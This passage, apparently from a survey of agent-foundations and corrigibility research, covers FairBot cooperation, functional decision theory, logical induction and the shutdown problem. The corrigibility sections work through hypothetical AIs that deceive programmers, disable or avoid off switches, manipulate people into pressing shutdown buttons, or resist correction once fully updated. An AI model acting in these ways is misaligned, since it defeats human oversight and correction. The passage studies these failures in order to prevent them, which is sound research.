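| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by defecting. Causal decision theory, a standard theory in which an agent chooses an action based on what it causes, therefore recommends defection. But if A and B are two copies of one program, they must do the same thing, so the only possible results are 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect. Causal decision theory does not take this into account because neither copy's action physically affects the other's.

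A program could read its opponent's code and cooperate if the code was identical to its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had studied agreements of this kind as "program equilibria", but an extra space in one copy is enough to break them. Mihály Bárász and five co-authors found a more robust method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

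When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect the search to fail and both to defect. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. Their rules are

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A

Suppose T proves "A and B". Then it proves each separately, so by these rules both programs cooperate. T can formalise this argument, so T proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B", so each program finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates. The same theorem that stops Parent from approving Child therefore lets two programs cooperate. This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different languages, provided that each can analyse the other's code.

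An opponent cannot exploit FairBot as long as T proves only true things, since FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will. But against a program that cooperates with everyone, FairBot gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 points. FairBot passes, but proving this requires assuming that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T would let FairBot "prove" that a defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system.

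These proof searches can in principle go on forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a similar result holds for programs that search only up to a sufficiently large limit. The results on FairBot do not answer a harder question that Soares and Fallenstein had asked, about how an agent should treat an opponent that does the same thing as itself only 98% of the time. No single program is best against every opponent. PrudentBot, for example, would do badly against a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional defectors.

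### Functional decision theory

MIRI wanted a general theory that would recommend cooperation with a copy without needing two programs to exchange proofs. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory had already moved in this direction, and the work on FairBot provided a precise mathematical example. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the mathematical function its reasoning computes. On this view, the choice also determines the output of every copy of that function, including one in somebody else's prediction.

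In the formula for expected utility, causal decision theory replaces P(*o* | *a*) with the probability of outcome *o* if this agent physically does *a*. Functional decision theory replaces it with the probability of *o* if the agent's decision function returns *a*. In the game against a copy, the function returns the same answer for both players, so cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1.

The difference also matters when someone predicts what an agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take an open box containing $1,000 as well. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Functional decision theory compares

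one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

and takes one box. Causal decision theory takes both, on the grounds that the money is either there or not and the choice cannot move it.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. It differs from functional decision theory in a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, and he already knows that she has rescued him, so he doesn't need evidence that she will. A follower of causal or evidential decision theory would therefore refuse to pay, and a driver who predicts people well leaves him in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so she rescues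 him.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to functional decision theory in 2019 with a case in which the prediction has already gone wrong. A player must take either the left-hand box, which is free, or the right-hand box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times puts a bomb in the left-hand box if she expects the player to take the right. In this case she has put the bomb there and left a note saying so. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, although the player can see that it contains a bomb. Its defenders reply that a person with this policy almost never meets the bomb and otherwise saves $100. That is a reason to want to be such a person before the prediction, but MacAskill argues that someone already looking at the bomb has a decisive reason to pay the $100.

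For MIRI's purposes, the larger gap in the theory was that it does not explain how to work out what would follow if a function returned a value other than its actual one. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what else would be true if 7 were even. A careless answer can mislead an agent. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof of this sentence S: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If it finds one, it takes the $5.

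Suppose T proves S. The program then takes the $5, so it does not take the $10, and "if I take the $10 I get nothing" is true because its first half is false. S is therefore true. This argument can be formalised in T, so T proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem T proves S. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agenda asked for a procedure that always identifies the best available action, and for a satisfactory account of these logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares stated clearly what the procedure should calculate, but had no general method for calculating it. They won some of the academic attention MIRI had hoped for in 2013. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published an article by Ben Levinstein and Soares defending the theory.

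### Putting probabilities on mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein introduce logical uncertainty with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not someone who has the complete plans and no time to work out which chute the ball will come from, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Any real agent is in this position most of the time, including whenever it runs a complicated program or considers what a successor will do.

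In July 2016 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised news of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". The breakthrough was *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published that September. They imagined a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence. A slow, separate process proves theorems and announces each one. The traders are all the programs that can decide what to buy and sell in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time.

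On any day, most sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems announced so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such markings, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader in this class can exploit them.

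Suppose a program prints an even number every day, but proving that any given number is even takes years. If the market keeps pricing sentences of the form "today's number is even" at 60 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof and collect a profit of 40 cents. It can then do the same with that day's sentence, and so on. It never risks more than 60 cents, and after 100 proofs it has made $40. Such a trader would exploit the market, so under the criterion the prices have to rise towards $1. This means the reasoner learns the pattern long before it has the proofs.

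Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. The probabilities converge, and in the limit they respect all the rules of logic. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient program, the reasoner gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. The reasoner also develops accurate beliefs about its own probabilities and learns to trust its future ones. For example, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability of more than 90%, then under that supposition it gives the sentence at least about 90% now. This is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for Parent, and it is possible because the reasoner is never completely certain.

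They also showed how to compute such prices. Each day, the algorithm considers a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those later on the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If the combined trader wants to buy a sentence, the price can rise until the trader no longer wants to buy or the price reaches $1. If any trader exploited the market, the combined trader's profits would be unlimited too, so no trader can.

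Nobody can run this algorithm at a useful scale. It has to calculate how the traders would fare under every marking of the sentences that is still possible, and 300 independent sentences have 2³⁰⁰ markings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It also searches for the prices by brute force. The guarantees concern only the long run, which a faster computer would not change. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about what the reasoner believes on any particular day.

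In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a satisfactory way to assign initial probabilities to logical sentences, one that a limited reasoner could approximate. They noted that an attractive earlier proposal had failed because no computer could approximate it. Logical induction comes closer than MIRI's other results to meeting this request, since it gives a definition, an algorithm and a long list of proven properties. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory because a superintelligence's reasoning would have to be trustworthy in situations where one mistake could be fatal, and logical induction's long-run guarantees do not cover those situations.

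### Embedded agency

When MIRI announced the breakthrough, it also said it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, about systems that learn from data. The mathematical work continued, and in 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant presented it in a new way in *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated posts. The posts contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head and affects it only through the controls. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and can alter her own mind. AIXI is like Alexei, while people and robots are like Emmy.

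Demski and Garrabrant argued that MIRI's separate problems all came from being in Emmy's position:

| Problem | What Emmy has to do |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Consider actions that she will not in fact take |
| Embedded world-models | Represent a world that is larger than she is and contains her |
| Robust delegation | Pass her goals on to a more capable successor |
| Subsystem alignment | Keep parts of herself from working towards other goals |

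In this scheme, logical uncertainty falls mainly under world-models, and Löb's theorem mainly under delegation, which also covers how people can give their goals to an AI. Subsystem alignment, which had no separate heading in 2014, concerns cases where an agent searches for a useful component and finds one that makes its own plans toward a slightly different goal.

Demski and Garrabrant saw the work as removing confusion about agents, not as a blueprint for an AI. They thought people's concepts of agents were wrong, since these worked for Alexei but failed for Emmy, and that it would be dangerous if the builders of a powerful AI were still using them. They said that in most cases they were not trying to connect a research problem with a particular way an AI might fail. They also denied that MIRI expected future AI to run on formal logic, or to fail because its designers had chosen the wrong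 decision theory, as readers had often supposed.

This answers the complaint that nobody would ever build a logical inductor, but it makes the programme harder to judge. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected their theory to help people design and evaluate practical systems, and one could at least check whether anyone was using it that way. It is harder to tell whether researchers have become less confused, or whether the people building AI would notice. The last step of the original method, approximating the ideal solution, had not produced a practical AI design from any of these results.

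### Work since MIRI

MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, but some former members and others continued the research. Much of the recent work returns to the problem of Parent and Child. In *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, May 2025), the first agent proves only that there will be safety proofs, instead of trying to prove safety directly as Parent did. Someone who trusts the proof system can then conclude that the successor will be safe, although the agent itself has not proved this.

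*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory. Such an agent can keep its design if it expects that changing it would not lead to better outcomes. It does not need to be certain that every choice its successor makes is right.

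Their results depend on assumptions about how well an agent can foresee its future decisions, which are hard to meet if the successor is more intelligent. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes one of these assumptions. It shows that if the agent's estimate of what its future self will achieve is wrong by ε, the final result is wrong by at most ε, so the error does not grow. This bound does not guarantee that the agent will tile.

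## Keeping an AI correctable

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed making an AI doubt its own goals to counter its reason to resist correction. From 2010, researchers at FHI, MIRI and CHAI looked for a mathematical way to remove that reason. They mostly studied the simplest case, a machine that people may want to switch off.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person first. But an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would probably leave them alone, even if it decided to turn on people, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

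One way to make the AI indifferent would be to set the utility of its destruction equal to the utility of a successful betrayal. The designers would have to know the second number, and if they knew it they would just lower it. Armstrong's method does not require them to understand the AI's utility function *u*, only to be able to modify it. They arrange for a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, to set off the explosives if the result is 1. For each possible history up to the measurement, let U₁ be the utility the AI expects if X = 1, and U₀ the utility it expects if X = 0. In every outcome where X = 1, the designers replace *u* with

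*v* = *u* − U₁ + U₀

and they leave all other outcomes as they were.

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 3 if the explosives go off and 100 if they do not. The correction adds 97 to every outcome with an explosion, so the AI expects 100 either way. If it later expects 120 without an explosion, the correction rises to 117. The AI therefore never gains by making an explosion more or less likely, and it behaves the same however likely an explosion is.

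Armstrong saw practical problems with this. People could not sort all possible worlds by their history, so the AI would have to do it and would therefore help build the safeguard against itself. He thought a self-improving AI would usually replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he could not guarantee it. The AI might also undermine the scheme from outside, for example by placing a higher value on betrayal in worlds where nobody makes the measurement.

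Armstrong later applied the idea of indifference to AIs that learn their values from people. Such an AI may manipulate its teachers, because its current values make it prefer to learn some values over others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this happens and describes an indifferent agent that has no motive to manipulate them.

### Why indifference was not enough

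Armstrong also worked with three MIRI researchers on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015), which gave the problem its usual name. *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, such an AI must tolerate people altering it or turning it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure people can still correct it after it has modified itself or built other machines.

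Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious idea of adding penalties for deception to the AI's utility function, because an AI with a motive to deceive would then search for a way of misleading people that the penalties did not cover. They thought it would be a mistake to build an AI that ran such a search, even if the search failed. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

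They then studied a small model in which an agent acts, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
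3. It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

It does not work to simply use U_S when someone presses the button and U_N when nobody does, because the agent will usually prefer one outcome and try to bring it about. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 7. If deceiving the programmers lowers the value of normal work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it deceives them. If the reward for shutdown is raised to 20, the agent does better when someone presses the button, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it may do something alarming to make people press it. A reward of exactly 10 would work, but only until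 the value the agent expected from normal work changed.

Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variation on Armstrong's correction. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*]

where *a* is its first action. The correction pays the agent what it would have expected from normal work and takes away what it expects from shutting down. They proved that the agent does shut down on command, and that it will not accept any loss in U_N, however small, to change the chance of someone pressing the button.

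The same proof shows that the agent will not accept any loss to keep itself stoppable. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it takes a little extra effort to make the machines halt when someone presses the button. With illustrative numbers, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Worth if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
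| Machines halt | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

U_S assigns very low utility to outcomes in which machines keep running during a shutdown, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that loss. The agent therefore has no incentive to spend effort preventing this, so it fails the fourth requirement.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The correction would make a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage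 after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the correction differently might remove the incentive to build the arm. They were less hopeful about solving the problem with the machines, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is the central idea of indifference. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict unless someone decides how much ordinary work an agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane immediately could hurt people.

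These results rule out one way of combining two utility functions, but they do not prove that corrigibility is impossible. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

### Learning agents that can be interrupted

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, have a simpler version of the problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. Half of its trips outside earn nothing, so a trip earns only 0.5 on average and the robot learns to stay inside, though the operator didn't intend this. A robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable the switch in the same way.

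Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that it does not count as part of the task. They called an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if it were never going to be interrupted again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action by adding the reward *r* to the value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount γ:

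Q-learning: *r* + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

Suppose a robot's best next action is worth 1, but half the time an operator forces it to stop, which is worth 0. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and an immediate reward *r* = 0, Q-learning estimates the current action's value as 0.9, while Sarsa's estimate averages 0.45. The interruptions don't affect Q-learning's estimate because it uses the value of the best next action, even when the robot is forced to take another. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption fixes this. They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. That result is a counterexample to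 the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist shutdown.

In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility, but the work is limited in scope. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent has a correct reward function, whereas people most need an off switch when the function is wrong. Their guarantees concern the long run, and interruptions have to be random at first so that the agent can still explore. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again also has no reason to keep its off switch working or to prepare for a scheduled shutdown, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

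### The off-switch game

CHAI's researchers wanted to give an AI a positive reason to let people stop it. They began with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each value it could have. The robot can score well only by finding out what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach it. The game made Yudkowsky's 2001 idea mathematically precise. Later work usually calls such games "assistance games".

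*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action only if it is good, so the three options are worth

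act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits without needing a special rule about off switches, because the human's decision gives it information about whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

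People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is above 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is more than one half, waiting is better only if *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

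Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They also gave the robot a bell-shaped range of estimates with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, so the first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended this analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

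The robot is sometimes right not to wait for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Making a robot as uncertain as possible about the human's wishes is not a solution either, since it would then be of little use. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about those wishes only by waiting. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

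### When the AI has nothing left to learn

MIRI made this limitation its main objection. In the example, if the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. Suppose the robot can instead block the switch, study people until it knows whether the action is good, and then act only if it is. This is worth 6, minus any value lost by studying, so the robot blocks the switch if that loss is less than 1.

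*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from MIRI's side of the debate, makes the general argument that an AI uncertain about its goal has a reason to defer to people only while they know something it does not. Once it has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and behaves as if its utility function were fixed. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it is ready to act.

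This would be harmless if the AI ended up with the right goal. But its conclusions from the evidence depend on the assumptions its designers gave it, and these may be wrong. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour. People can delay it by withholding the answer, but once it learns that they like red, it no longer needs them.

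Making the AI believe that it can never finish learning its true goal does not help much. The AI defers to people because it thinks their actions are evidence about that goal. If they are, it can learn the goal by watching people, and if they are not, it has no reason to let people take over.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, showed how an ordinary programming error could have this effect. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. The robot then believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it takes this action even if the human tells it not to. It loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which outweighs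 everything the human can gain in the rest.

Adding an off switch to this game does not help. The faulty robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make it stop. The theorems about assistance games do not apply, because they assume the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct apart from the uncertainty it knows it has.

Carey then considered a robot hard-coded by its programmers to obey the order. The human can now tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average. This setup fails again if the robot can avoid situations where the order would reach it. Giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as for continuing, a simple form of Armstrong's indifference, works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly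 by avoiding it, perhaps because it can use the parts for something else.

Carey concluded that an off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He wanted a small module, simple enough for people to check rigorously, that could override the rest of the AI even if its reward function and beliefs were badly wrong. The rest of the AI would need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but did not construct one.

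Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the objection in comments that Astral Codex Ten printed. Russell thought MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would do. With a broad range of possible goals, it would act cautiously, observe and ask permission. If it only wanted to keep observing, and this was certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with letting it. If there was any chance of harm, it should ask permission to observe too. He added that even if the designers had left out humanity's true utility function, a close substitute might give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve without help.

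Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when it expects more information not to be worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that, with any learning rule people know how to write, the average of its remaining guesses about human values would be so far off that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an aligned sovereign, but that AI would still not let anyone correct the rule.

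As Astral Codex Ten observes, the central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell is right that uncertainty helps with any mistake the AI already considers possible. But his 99.9% figure assumes that a small error in the goal causes a small loss, which contradicts the argument from the complexity of value. Carey's example needs only one wrong sign, a much less foolish mistake than believing that people want nothing but paperclips. An assistance game may therefore be a good way to make an AI useful and cautious, but it is a poor last resort, because the off switch stops working in some of the cases where people most need it.

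### Newer proposals

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the 2015 problem and proved three theorems about it. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions of rationality will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means sacrificing something they value, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. The theorems also indicate which conditions a designer could drop. Thornley chose to drop completeness, the condition that an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

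Exact indifference is fragile, since any small bonus on one side turns it into a preference. Thornley's agent instead has no preference at all between a shorter life and a longer one, and a small bonus does not create one. It only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose that resisting shutdown costs it one coin:

| | If it stops early | If it stops late | Chance of stopping early |
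|---|---|---|---|
| Does not resist | 2 coins | 10 coins | 50% |
| Resists | 1 coin | 9 coins | 10% |

An agent that maximises the expected number of coins resists, because resisting is worth 8.2 coins (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9) instead of 6. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities. It compares 2 coins with 1 and 10 with 9, and does not resist because resisting yields fewer coins in both cases. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small simulated grids. If an agent gave up nothing by resisting, or gained from it, as in Carey's example of the reusable parts, the comparison would no longer give it a reason not to resist. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown will nearly always mean giving something up, but it is unknown how reliably a much more capable system would keep such unusual preferences.

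Other proposals make correction or shutdown the AI's only goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), that goal is to be shut down. If such an AI escaped its designers' control, it would be more likely to switch itself off than to take over the world. It would also have a motive to frighten or trick people into pressing the button, a problem Soares and colleagues warned about, but the paper argues that designers can overcome this.

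Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that an AI should have corrigibility as its only goal. "Corrigibility" (2015) had asked for an agent that accepts correction and otherwise maximises its normal utility function, U_N, but Harms thought any second goal would give the AI something to defend against its operators. He also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and repair its remaining faults. Critics doubt this, because the AI might lack the part of corrigibility that makes it accept repairs. In 2025 Harms reported that his mathematical definition of corrigibility was seriously flawed. Even if the proposal worked, everyone else would depend on the operators' intentions, as with MIRI's task AI, because the AI would do what its operators wanted.

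CHAI's researchers kept the assistance game but dropped some of its simplifying assumptions. The original off-switch game took for granted that the human could see everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), of which Russell is a co-author, considers what happens when each player knows things the other does not. Suppose an AI is about to install a program on a customer's computer. Only the AI knows whether it has version A or version B, and only the human knows whether the computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and the AI can ask for permission but cannot say which version it has:

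| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | −1 | 10 |
| Version B | 10 | −10 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by agreeing whenever the computer is old, and the pair average 2.25. If the AI instead installs version A without asking and asks only about version B, the human knows that any request is about version B. She then agrees only on old computers, and the average rises to 4.75. Their best plan therefore has the AI bypass a perfectly rational human half the time, including one case in which she would have stopped it. Letting the AI tell the human more can also make it defer less often, because a limited channel can make new plans worthwhile.

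*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with a different obstacle, which is that a person's actions may not reveal enough about what they want. Someone who wants tea starts by filling the kettle. Someone who wants coffee might equally well fill the kettle or grind the beans. If the AI thinks tea and coffee are equally likely and sees the person fill the kettle, it can raise its confidence in tea only to

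0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = ⅔

even if the person never makes mistakes. The remedy is for people to choose actions that show what they want, such as taking out the tea bags first, and for the AI to interpret their actions with this in mind.

The Center's researchers have also begun to test assistance games on a larger scale, although by the 2020s most AI companies were instead training their models on people's comparisons between answers. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish. This is good evidence that an AI can act usefully while uncertain about a complicated goal. It does not test MIRI's objection, because the researchers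 knew what kinds of house people might want to build and could give the assistant a suitable range of guesses, whereas nobody has a comparable range for human values.

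## How outside reviewers judged the mathematical programme

By 2016 MIRI had been doing mathematics full time for three years, and few people outside it could judge whether the results were good. The problems were unusual and did not belong to a single academic field. Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and found the work so hard to evaluate that it organised its own review.

### The 2016 review

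Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. It wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and to avoid work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's four technical advisers. The others were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and kept their names secret.

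| Work | Topic | Readers | Verdict on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Programs that reason about programs like themselves | Two advisers, one academic | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
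| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | Christiano and Daniel Dewey | None published |

Dewey, formerly of FHI, was the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer.

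The paper on HOL, a formal logic that people use to check proofs by computer, returns to the problem of Parent and Child. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that lets HOL reason about its own proofs. In principle, a program could then approve a successor that approves another, for *n* generations, if the user assumes that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an academic's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The academic called the results an important milestone, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried them on any program that updates itself.

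*Inductive Coherence* describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves with more computing time. One academic objected that the time needed was doubly exponential. If the method takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the number of steps at *n* = 10 has 309 digits. Someone who had to act early would also have no way of knowing how far the current estimate was from the final one. One of the advisers argued that a machine certain to reason well eventually may still be dangerous today, and that a machine that misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, a correction that stops Q-learning from systematically overestimating how good its options are.

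One academic found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and another thought its conclusions added very little to existing knowledge. Open Philanthropy's advisers judged that all the reviewed work together was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

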